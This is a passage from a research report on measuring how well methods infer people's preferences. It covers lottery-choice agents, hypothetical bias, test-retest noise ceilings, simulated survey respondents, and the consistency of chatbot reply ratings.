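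Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, prompts worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage among people whose decisions departed from expected utility in a well-known way. For example, they might take a sure prize over an 80% chance of a bigger one, but choose the bigger prize when both chances are divided by four. Each additional pattern of this kind, up to four, was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for the prompt agent and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices.

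Subjects also chose which of the two agents should decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that matched them better, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.133). Most followed their beliefs about which agent was more accurate, but those beliefs were often wrong. Some of the apparent misjudgment may be noise in the test, since each of the 13 choices is worth almost eight percentage points and a single one can determine which agent counts as better for a given subject. Even so, the result gives little reason to replace a test on held-out choices with users' impressions.

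The study's held-out questions were similar to ones the subjects had already seen. One easy and one hard question reappeared with the stakes multiplied by ten, and the other easy and hard questions differed only slightly from the originals. The session took 27 minutes on average. This is a fair test of an agent that will face similar choices, and it probably favors the agent that saw the earlier choices. It doesn't show that 13 lottery choices would predict how someone chooses a pension.

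### How the mix of questions sets the score

The 74% also depends on which questions the researchers included. Each set of 13 had two easy questions, in which one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average. Six "behavioral" questions tested for the departures from expected utility described above, and five "hard" ones offered lotteries that were difficult to rank. The agent with the choices matched 99% of the easy answers, 70% of the behavioral ones and 69% of the hard ones. Weighting these by the number of questions gives the headline figure:

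(2 × 99 + 6 × 70 + 5 × 69) / 13 = 74%

Now suppose the test had contained seven easy questions, three behavioral and three hard:

(7 × 99 + 3 × 70 + 3 × 69) / 13 = 85%

The agent is no better at anything, but its score has gone up by 11 points.

Easy questions also hide how much a method has inferred about a particular person, because it can answer them without any information about that person. The agent with no information matched 65% of choices overall. Even if it got both easy questions right for everyone, it matched about 59% on the other 11. The agent with all 13 choices matched about 70% on those 11, so adding a person's choices raised the match rate by at most about 11 points on the questions where people differ.

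The mix of item types could not have changed the winner in this experiment, since the agent with the choices led on all three. But when one method is better on easy items and another on hard ones, the test writer's choice of mix can unintentionally decide which method wins. Two simple remedies are to report the score for each type of item and to choose a mix that resembles the decisions the method will face. The mix can affect results in the same way on benchmarks for reward models, which this report discusses later.

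### Whether anything was at stake

Many choice datasets come from surveys in which people's answers have no consequences for them. A model can predict held-out answers from such a survey very well and still be wrong about what people will buy. Economists have measured this hypothetical bias, mentioned earlier, for decades by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay.

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery is a common procedure for getting people to say honestly what something is worth to them. It asks a person for the most she would pay and then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she has to buy at that price. Otherwise she can't buy. If a mug is worth $10 to her, her best policy is to say $10, because she would overpay by $2 if she said $14 and the draw was $12, and she would miss a bargain if she said $6 and the draw was $8.

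Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 115 comparisons of hypothetical and real willingness to pay from 77 studies of private goods and services. On average, the hypothetical figures were 21% higher, so someone who would really pay $10 would say about $12. In 16 of the comparisons, the hypothetical figure was lower.

More surprisingly, Schmidt and Bijmolt found *conjoint analysis* less accurate than asking people directly what they would pay, although marketing textbooks recommend it because it feels more like shopping. In conjoint analysis, people choose repeatedly among products that differ in several features, including price, and an analyst uses those choices to work out what they would pay. They estimate from their model that conjoint analysis overstates what people would pay for everyday goods by 19%, compared with 9% for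 direct questions. For specialty goods, which take more effort to search for and compare, the figures are 40% and 28%.

One explanation they offer is that people make the first choice in a series more or less arbitrarily and then stay consistent with it. If so, their later answers would be easy to predict from their earlier ones, and a method could score very well on held-out survey answers while getting the price wrong.

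Hypothetical bias varies by field. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Bias was often negligible in health studies and common in consumer and transport research, while the environmental evidence was mixed. Earlier meta-analyses, mostly of surveys that ask for a value directly, had estimated that hypothetical answers could distort valuations by a factor of 1.2 to 3.13.

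Haghani and colleagues also found that many studies got the total wrong but the trade-offs roughly right. A survey may overstate how many people will buy a phone at all, yet correctly estimate how much battery life they would give up for a better camera. An evaluator can limit their claims to what the data support, which may be a ranking of features but not a sales forecast.

The bias can affect forecasts of behavior as well as prices. Méango and colleagues used a retirement study that asked people under 65 in 2016 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health were good or poor. The answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. People's actual behavior by 2018 implied a smaller effect. Adjusting for hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people made little difference to the estimate from actual behavior,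 so Méango and colleagues attributed most of the gap to hypothetical bias.

Researchers can reduce the problem by giving survey choices real consequences. In an *incentive-aligned* conjoint study, for example, the researcher might draw one of a participant's choices at random and make it binding. In *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, a meta-analysis of 134 effect sizes from 34 articles, Schramm (2025) found that real stakes raised the hit rate, the share of choices predicted correctly, by 12%. The gain was larger for durable goods and services, and it grew with the probability that a choice would pay out. This last result is relevant to Ellis and Huang's experiment, where each of a subject's final 13 choices had about a 1 in 52 chance of paying out.

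A more demanding test compares predictions with choices people later make in the market. Wlömert and Eggers, in *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, surveyed 2,679 music consumers before a streaming service launched, then checked five months after the launch who had signed up. Real stakes in the survey improved the forecasts. Few studies of preference inference test predictions on choices that differ from the original ones in both occasion and context, as this one did.

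Paying people doesn't remove every distortion. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, whose experiments Haghani and colleagues review, found a clear hypothetical bias when people chose donations to a wildlife campaign and none when they chose a voucher for themselves. They suggest that people overstate their generosity because it makes them feel good about themselves. People who give real money in front of an experimenter may enjoy the same feeling, so the paid choices could overstate what they would give at home.

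### Predicting people's mistakes

Suppose someone misreads a 1% chance of winning as 10% and takes a gamble she would otherwise have refused. A model that predicts she will take the gamble scores higher than one that predicts she will refuse it, even though refusing is what she would have wanted had she read the odds correctly.

The prediction competition may be an example of this. The most successful entries built on a model called BEAST, which allows for people who don't understand or don't believe the description of a lottery. Prospect theory and similar models assume that people understand and believe it. When Plonsky and colleagues compared the models on lotteries with fully stated odds and no feedback, BEAST scored 15.2 equivalent observations and the best of the classical models they tried scored 7.2. If some participants were confused, part of BEAST's lead came from predicting their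 confusion. A later section discusses whether departures from expected utility are themselves mistakes.

Held-out choices are the right ground truth when the goal is only to predict what people will do. A transit agency deciding how many buses to run needs to know how many people will turn up, including those who misread the timetable. A model of what riders would want with perfect information would lead it to run the wrong number of buses, so the data should include choices based on misreadings.

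The reply is harder to make for Ellis and Huang's agents, which choose lotteries on people's behalf, because a match counts as a success even when the subject chose badly. Ellis and Huang note that in less tidy settings, a person's true preferences may be unclear because what she says and what she does can differ, as when she overweights immediate rewards or answers in a way that makes her look good. An agent that has learned from a year of her late-night purchases could correctly predict the next one and place an order that she returns in the morning.

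## Measuring how repeatable people's answers are

Suppose a method correctly predicts 70% of someone's choices between two options. If she would make all the same choices again tomorrow, the method is missing a lot. If she picks at random in half of them, no method could get more than 75% right on average, and 70% is very good. To find out which is true, an evaluator has to ask her the same questions more than once.

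A person's test-retest agreement is the share of questions on which they give the same answer when asked again. It puts limits on the noise ceiling, the best score any method could reach, but the two figures usually differ.

### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose Ana picks a comedy over a documentary with probability p, and one evening's choice has no effect on the next. Two of her choices match if both are comedies or both are documentaries, so

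agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A method that knows p should predict her more likely choice every time. It will be right with probability

ceiling = max(p, 1 − p)

If p, the probability that Ana makes her usual choice, is 0.8, then two of her choices on the same question agree 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04), while the ceiling on a method's accuracy is 80%. The method can predict Ana's choices better than her own earlier choices do because an earlier choice is sometimes her unusual one, which the method never predicts.

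Most tests have many questions, and p varies among them. Two people could both repeat 68% of their answers and still have different ceilings:

- One has a favorite on every question and picks it 80% of the time. Her ceiling is 80%.
- The other always gives the same answer to 36% of the questions and tosses a coin for the remaining 64%. He repeats all of the firm answers and half of the coin tosses, which makes 68%. Nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time, so his ceiling is also 68%.

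These are the two extremes. If the agreement rate is *a*, the ceiling lies between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2. The lower limit holds because p² + (1 − p)² is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of them. The upper limit comes from assuming every question is equally firm and solving the agreement formula for p. A mix of firm and shaky questions can only lower the ceiling from there. By repeating each question many times, an evaluator can see which ones are firm and so narrow the range.

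The ceiling also depends on what information the method has. If Ana picks comedies when she is tired and documentaries when she isn't, a method with access to her work calendar could beat 80%. In the formulas, p is the probability of a choice given all the information available to the method.

### When one answer affects the next

These formulas assume that the two answers are independent, but memory can easily make the second depend on the first. Suppose Ana still has a p of 0.8, but half the time she remembers her first answer and repeats it. Her agreement rises to 84%, the average of 100% and 68%. An evaluator would then estimate a ceiling between 84% and 91%, although no method could predict more than 80% of the choices she makes without remembering an earlier answer.

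If Ana's taste changes between two sessions, her answers will agree less, even if they were perfectly predictable within each session. A short gap between sessions makes people more likely to repeat answers they remember, while a long gap gives their preferences more time to change.

### Who should get the kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make the same moral choices many times and tried to keep them from noticing the repetition. Participants read about two fictional patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The larger of the two studies analyzed data from 52 people, who saw each of these six pairs twice per session.

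The researchers defined stability as the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose more often. This estimates the ceiling, max(p, 1 − p), rather than the agreement rate. In the larger study, stability was at least 99% on three pairs that nearly everyone judged the same way, and between 86% and 88% on three controversial pairs. The measure runs slightly high because chance usually puts one patient ahead. Someone who decided 20 answers by coin toss would score 59% on average, rather than 50%.

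In one controversial pair, Patient B would gain 20 years of life and Patient A only 10, but A had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. Participants chose Patient A in 53% of all answers, but on average each person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. A method that used only the patients' details could therefore predict at most 53% of the answers correctly, while one that also used each participant's usual answer could reach about 86%.

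Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On that pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. People also changed their answers more often when a model of their other choices rated the two patients as nearly equal. A random utility model predicts this, since two options of equal value are equally likely to be chosen.

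Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients. When the researchers simulated a person who always followed a fixed rule, the session models still agreed on only 89%. More than half of the apparent inconsistency would therefore have shown up even in perfectly consistent people, because 60 choices are too few to determine a model precisely.

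*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of the same kind, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often on harder pairs. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. Their error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

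A lower ceiling would produce a gap like that even if the method worked equally well for everyone. But in the least stable group, errors also grew as the test questions got further from the training session, and this trend was significant for three of the four training sessions. If these people's choices had only varied randomly around a fixed preference, the error rate would have stayed level, so at least some of them were probably changing how they decided.

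Many participants based their choices on fewer of the patients' details in later sessions, so it is unclear which answers should count as ground truth. If they were getting tired, the early answers are the better target, but if they were working out what mattered to them, the later ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons too.

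### Scoring a method against what is achievable

Once an evaluator has an estimate of the ceiling, she can work out how much of the achievable improvement a method delivers. Fudenberg and co-authors call this *completeness*, and introduced it in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019):

completeness = (baseline error − method's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

Suppose a test has an 80% ceiling and a naive method gets half the answers right. The baseline error is 50% and the lowest achievable error is 20%. A method that is right 70% of the time has an error of 30%, so its completeness is (50 − 30)/(50 − 20), or 67%.

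Completeness depends on what information a method can use, because the lowest achievable error is the lowest that any method could reach with the same information. For the kidney pair above, with a coin toss as the baseline, a method that always predicts Patient A is 100% complete if it can use only the patients' details, because those details can't support a better prediction. If it can also use each participant's past choices, the same prediction is only 8% complete.

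A model can also score high on completeness just because it is flexible, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) says of machine-learning methods. Fudenberg and co-authors therefore pair completeness with *restrictiveness*, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a test of how well a model can fit invented data. If a model could fit almost any pattern, its fit to the real data doesn't explain much. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter version of completeness that scores the whole range of predictions a theory makes, while the original measure considers only the version of the theory that fits best.

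Correlations need a different adjustment. When people's answers are noisy, even a perfect method correlates imperfectly with them. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the predictions)

Reliability here is the correlation between two rounds of the same measurement. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) corrects for imperfect reliability when testing language models that imitated 1,052 American adults. On survey questions with ordered answers, the simulations' predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers, and people's answers two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.76. Dividing 0.64 by √0.76 gives a corrected correlation of 0.73, which rises to 0.74 after allowing for slight inconsistency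 in the simulations.

The highest correlation any method could expect with those answers is √0.76, or 0.87, which, as with agreement, is above the retest figure. The corrected correlation estimates how well a method tracks a person's typical answer. It is higher than the correlation with her next answer, so an evaluator should report both. The correction assumes that the errors in the two rounds are unrelated. If people remember their first answers, reliability looks too high and the correction is too small.

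### Simulated people and the 85% figure

Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each participant for about two hours, then gave the transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. In the 2024 version of their study, participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior, and answered them again two weeks later. The simulations reproduced the participants' first answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did.

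Researchers calculate this *normalized accuracy* by dividing a simulation's accuracy by the person's own retest agreement. It allows for inconsistency in people's answers, but it gives credit for answers that anyone could guess. A 2026 revision of the study, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, reports enough figures to calculate completeness as well. The last column below shows completeness, with the most common answer as the baseline and people's 79.5% retest agreement as a provisional ceiling.

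| What made the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Share of achievable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

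Predicting the most common answer for everyone already gives a normalized accuracy of 75%, and the simulation from demographics barely improves on that. The interview clearly helps, but closes only half of the gap.

Even these shares are probably too high, because the true ceiling can be above 79.5%. However many options a question has, the ceiling is at most the square root of the agreement rate, which works out to 89% here. With a ceiling of 89%, the simulation from the interview and surveys would have achieved 45% of the possible gain instead of 67%.

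The same participants also played games in which they divided real money or decided whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation based on the interview and surveys missed their choices by an average of 0.29, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's repeated choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21. Knowing more about a person therefore didn't improve the predictions, although there was plenty of room for improvement. These were also the study's only individual predictions about choices with money at stake.

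In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a public dataset for similar tests. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions, then repeated 88 of the questions at least two weeks later. People's retest accuracy averaged 82%. The simulations, or "digital twins", reached 72%, which is 88% of people's retest accuracy (the normalized accuracy).

Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited these people back for 19 new studies and added the baselines that the earlier test lacked (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025). Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83%. Random answers scored 62.9%. A language model given no information about the person scored 73.4%, one given the person's demographics scored 74.6%, and one given their answers to all 500 questions scored 74.8%. The difference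 between the last two could easily be chance.

If people's retest accuracy on the new questions were also about 82%, the full twins would have a normalized accuracy of 92%, but adding the 500 answers would have closed only about a sixth of the gap between a generic model's accuracy and people's retest accuracy.

Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins captured differences between people. For each outcome, they correlated the twins' answers with those of their human counterparts, and the average correlation was only 0.20. Noise in people's answers can't explain a figure that low, because even if the retest correlation were just 0.5, Spearman's correction would raise the average only to about 0.28. The twins still did better than simulations from demographics, which averaged 0.15.

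The two projects' findings differ on how much personal detail helps, which may be because they tested different things. Park and colleagues tested mostly attitudes, using surveys and interviews that covered related topics, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions came from new experiments. The results from the money games fit this explanation, since detailed self-reports didn't help there either. Park and colleagues also used a later model, which may account for some of the difference.

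### Ratings of chatbot replies

Developers of reward models rarely ask the same person to judge the same output twice, but the PRISM dataset happens to contain some repeats. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, some of whom took part again in *PRISM-X* (2026). Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models replied to a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number.

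Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had rated both. In 19.9% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person greeted a model with "Hello" on three occasions, got a friendly offer of help each time, and gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues did a similar analysis of PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were. Scores for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that many ratings don't reflect a genuine preference.

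Both percentages include cases that aren't true repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical replies, and 44 of those also came from the same model. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold but a much wider pool of pairs, the inconsistency rate is 54.9%, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a repeat.

The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four pairs differed in how harmful they were. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. These are better estimates of how much wording alone affects scores, though they rest on very few prompts.

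People in PRISM rated replies side by side, so even a true repeat may have appeared next to different replies. A plain greeting may deserve a lower score beside a livelier one. This could explain a shift of 15 points, but it is hard to explain the shift from 10 to 100 this way.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 strict repeats by likely cause and classed 25 of them (57%) as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real preference. They had picked these 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the 57% doesn't apply to ratings in general. They classified each case by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, and decided that no one could for any of the 18 greetings and similar pleasantries.

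The paper claims that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. In the appendix, however, keeping only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two together.

These verdicts were also easy to overturn, because each came from a sample of five annotators and Li and colleagues had deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts. This analysis also used "inconsistent" in a different sense, to describe annotators whose scores varied a lot among different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm. Someone who carefully separated mild prompts from severe ones could therefore be classed as inconsistent.

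### Whether a better noise model is enough

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that existing statistical methods can handle unreliable answers. A modeler can estimate a separate β, the reliability multiplier in the choice formula, for each annotator, or let it vary by type of question. Answers from an annotator whose β is near zero then have almost no effect on the inferred preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are possible, but argue that different problems need different remedies. They say developers should discard an annotator's rating of a greeting if she has no preference about it, but fix the question if her rating depends on the wording. Their strongest example is a pair of PluriHarms prompts that both ask for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored them 100 and 0, and the average score was 80 for one wording and 65 for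 the other. The difference in averages is more important because collecting more answers tends to cancel out random errors but not a shared reaction to wording.

A modeler could also include the effect of a question's wording in the model, if the data include both versions of the question. But even with a better noise model, she needs to ask people the same questions again to tell an annotator who answers at random from one with unusual but firm tastes.

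Repeating questions can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is too few to judge individuals precisely. If an annotator gives the same answer 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Across 100 such annotators, the margin shrinks to about 2 points, which is precise enough to usefully bound the ceiling for the whole dataset.

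## Comparing the result with what people say they want

Repeating a question shows whether a person's answer is stable, but not why they gave it. A fitted model suggests a reason, for example that Ana picked one home over another mainly because of its size. Held-out choices can't always confirm that reason, so evaluators often ask the person what mattered to them.

### Fitting the weights and asking for them

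Suppose Ana wants to rent a home, and an analyst wants to know how much she cares about size and quiet. The usual model multiplies the home's score on each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. If Ana's weights are 3 for size and 1 for quiet, a home that is one point better on size and two points worse on quiet than another scores 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1 unit higher overall. By the choice formula, she chooses it over the other home 73% of the time.

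The analyst doesn't know these weights, so he records many of Ana's choices and finds the weights that make those choices most probable. He then asks her how much she cared about each attribute, on a scale from 0 to 100, and correlates her answers with the fitted weights. The correlation measures only how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. If the fitted weights for size, quiet and kitchen are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the correlation is a perfect 1 whether Ana reports 90, 30 and 10 or 50, 20 and 10.

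Now suppose Ana says she cared mostly about quiet, while the fit puts all the weight on size. Several things could have gone wrong:

- Ana may be mistaken about her reasons.
- The bigger homes may also have been the quieter ones, so the fit credited the wrong attribute.
- The analyst may have measured quiet by distance from a main road, while Ana was thinking about the neighbors.
- She may have made too few choices for the fit to be precise.
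- She may have told him what she values in a home generally, and not what decided these particular choices.

Only the first is a failure of self-knowledge. The analyst can guard against some of the others by varying the attributes independently. He can also test whether the method recovers the weights of simulated choosers, whose weights he already knows. Finally, he can fit each half of Ana's choices separately and compare the two sets of weights. If they differ, he shouldn't use them to grade her answers.

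### Homes and films

The most careful recent test is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three of them, each participant made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes in a table. Two of these used hypothetical rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. The third used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

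The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report on it. Afterward, participants said how much they had cared about each attribute. The table shows the average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights.

| Choices | Everyone | Without people who used one attribute | Three heaviest attributes only |
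|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

About half the participants in the homes studies, and 15% in the films study, based their choices on a single attribute. They could score close to 1 just by naming it. Leaving these participants out lowers the averages only slightly. People could also score well by knowing which attributes they had ignored, which the last column accounts for. For homes, people could still tell their important attributes apart, but they were noticeably worse at this for films.

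People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues asked about three shortcuts: relying on one attribute, counting each attribute either fully or not at all, and noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported whether they had used each of the three, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

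These shortcuts also affect the fitted weights. Only 40% of participants used none of them and weighed everything as the textbook model assumes. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s fitted that model to everybody, and many concluded that people know little about their own choices. At least some of that apparent ignorance may have come from fitting the wrong model. Morris and colleagues allowed for the shortcuts, and when they tested their method on simulated choosers, the fitted weights matched the true ones almost perfectly.

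### Could an onlooker have said the same?

People can accurately report what they want by observing their own choices instead of looking inward. Ana, for example, might notice that she kept picking the bigger home and conclude that size mattered to her. Her report would then be only a second analysis of the choices the model used, so its agreement with the model would not be independent evidence that the model is right.

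To find out how far this could explain the results, Morris and colleagues recruited 600 observers and analyzed data from the 421 who passed their quality checks. Each watched all the choices of one earlier participant, clicked the same buttons, and then reported the weights that person had used. The researchers paid observers for accuracy, which they had not done for the choosers.

The choosers' average correlation was still 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. A good deal of the choosers' accuracy on homes could therefore have come from watching themselves or from knowing what people usually want in a home. Observers could work out much less about films, so more of what the choosers reported there was information that the choices didn't make obvious.

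The choosers' advantage could also come from private knowledge, such as memories of earlier house-hunting. Morris and colleagues doubt this explains all of it, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. They also couldn't explain why some participants were nearly perfect and others worse than chance. Questionnaires about how introspective people consider themselves did not predict accuracy, so an evaluator can't use them to decide whose reports to trust.

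The results surprised decision scientists. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 of them, the average forecast for the correlation was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

### Reasons people don't see

The forecasts were consistent with *Telling more than we can know*, an influential 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgments. When asked for reasons, people offer a plausible theory about what should have mattered, and their answers are right only when that theory happens to be correct. In one demonstration, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why.

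In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect now known as *choice blindness*. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and readily gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

Choice blindness shows that the fluency of an explanation is no evidence that it is true. It doesn't show that people are usually wrong about choices they did make. A single choice between two similar faces also gives people little evidence about their own preferences, while someone who has traded size against traffic 100 times has much more.

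The stocking experiment is a more serious challenge because nobody would think to mention the influence it found. Morris and colleagues asked only about the nine attributes in the table. If a home's position on the screen also swayed someone, failing to say so did not lower her measured accuracy. Morris and colleagues argue that their figures are lower bounds, since errors in the fitted model make people look less accurate than they are. This is reasonable for random errors, but it applies only to the influences they asked about.

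### What people reward in chatbot replies

Outside the laboratory, analysts often have to choose the attributes themselves after the data have been collected. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did this with the PRISM ratings described in the previous section. Before talking to a chatbot, participants had used sliders to say how important it was that an AI system be factual, safe, creative and so on. Using data on 1,396 people and 29,347 replies, Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined whether people who gave a quality a higher priority also rewarded it more when they rated replies.

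They chose a computer-measurable feature of the text as a proxy for each of seven qualities. For example, they counted numbers and capitalized words as a proxy for "factual and informative", and phrases such as "on the other hand" as a proxy for covering several viewpoints. They then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered a reply's rating compared with other replies to the same prompt.

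By this measure, people's stated priorities barely predicted how they scored replies. When a person rated a quality one standard deviation above her other priorities, a one-standard-deviation increase in the matching feature added only 0.09 extra points to her score for a reply, on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval: −0.08 to 0.25).

However, most of the features were poor stand-ins for the qualities they were meant to capture. Participants had also judged how factual, safe or creative their favorite reply was. Replies dense with numbers and capitalized words hardly seemed more factual to them, though longer replies did.

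Chen and colleagues therefore measured each quality instead by how other participants had judged the model that wrote the reply. If people generally found a model factual, all of its replies counted as factual. The same comparison now gave 0.93 points instead of 0.09. When the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, the figure fell to −0.06, so people who said they valued factuality were favoring models that others found factual rather than just models that everyone liked.

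The effect is real but modest, with a standard deviation of extra length adding 5.56 points. The two measures also differ in how noisy they are, as well as in how closely they match what people had in mind. One averages many people's judgments, which removes a lot of noise, while the other counts a feature in a single reply. Chen and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the improvement.

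#### Asking for shorter answers

The survey had no question about length, although length affected ratings more than any other measured feature. Some participants still mentioned it in comments on their conversations. Participants who asked for shorter replies more often in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points per standard deviation in how often they asked. The result was similar when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. The seven sliders, read as relative priorities, did not predict how much weight a person gave to length.

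The software that searched the comments for these requests found only about a fifth of them, and roughly a quarter of the comments it flagged contained no such request. It is encouraging that an association appeared despite such rough measurement. The association also suggests that developers would learn more about how long replies should be by asking about length than by asking about helpfulness.

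Participants had also given reasons for preferring particular replies. These reasons closely matched participants' ratings of the reply on the quality in question (standardized association 0.55) but barely matched the text features (0.01). Participants gave both sets of ratings together, after the conversation, so some of the agreement may come from wanting to be consistent.

#### Little help with prediction

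Knowing what someone says she wants should also help predict which reply she will prefer. Chen and colleagues added various kinds of information to a simple model that had ranked 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly without any personal information.

| Change to the simple model | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add the person's comments about length and formatting | +0.13 |
| Add her taste for particular models, from other conversations | +0.13 |
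| Add her weights on text features, from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add her stated priorities, matched with text features | −0.23 |
| Add her demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Replacing the model helped more than eight times as much as the best personal information. But a person's past ratings helped no more than her comments, so the table isn't evidence that behavior is more informative than words. In the lottery experiment described earlier, choices did three points better than written instructions, but those subjects had made 13 decisions designed to bring out their differences.

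The PRISM participants held a median of six conversations each, which is too few to estimate anyone's personal weights. Chen and colleagues found good evidence that people differ in how much they reward length. But when they split each person's conversations in half and estimated her weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Using all the conversations would raise the reliability to about 0.04. By Spearman's formula, even a person who knew her own weights perfectly could expect them to correlate with the fitted weights at only about 0.2 (the square root of 0.04).

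A low correlation would therefore be almost no evidence about self-knowledge here. The tests of priorities and of length requests avoid this problem because they measure a trend across all participants, which doesn't require an accurate estimate for any one of them.

### Readers' tastes

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar et al., 2025) collected many more choices per person. Sixty readers answered survey questions about their reading habits, favorite genres and the qualities they look for in a text. They then read 100 pairs of passages, each about 150 words long, and picked the one they preferred from each pair.

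A language model trained on some of a reader's choices predicted 76% of the rest. The best method that used survey answers and demographics to distinguish readers predicted 62%, or 63% for readers whose choices were left out of its training data. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated tastes were of limited use. They suggest that the survey may have left out what mattered, that 60 readers may be too few to learn how survey answers relate to choices, or that readers' answers may contradict their choices.

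The 76% is probably too high. The researchers tested the model after each of ten passes through the training data and kept the best test accuracy, and each test contained at most ten pairs. If they chose the best pass separately for each test, luck could have raised the figure a lot. Choosing by coin toss on ten pairs, and keeping the best of ten attempts, would give 74% on average. The actual inflation would be smaller, because successive versions of one model resemble each other much more than separate rounds of coin tosses do, but we can't tell from the paper by how much.

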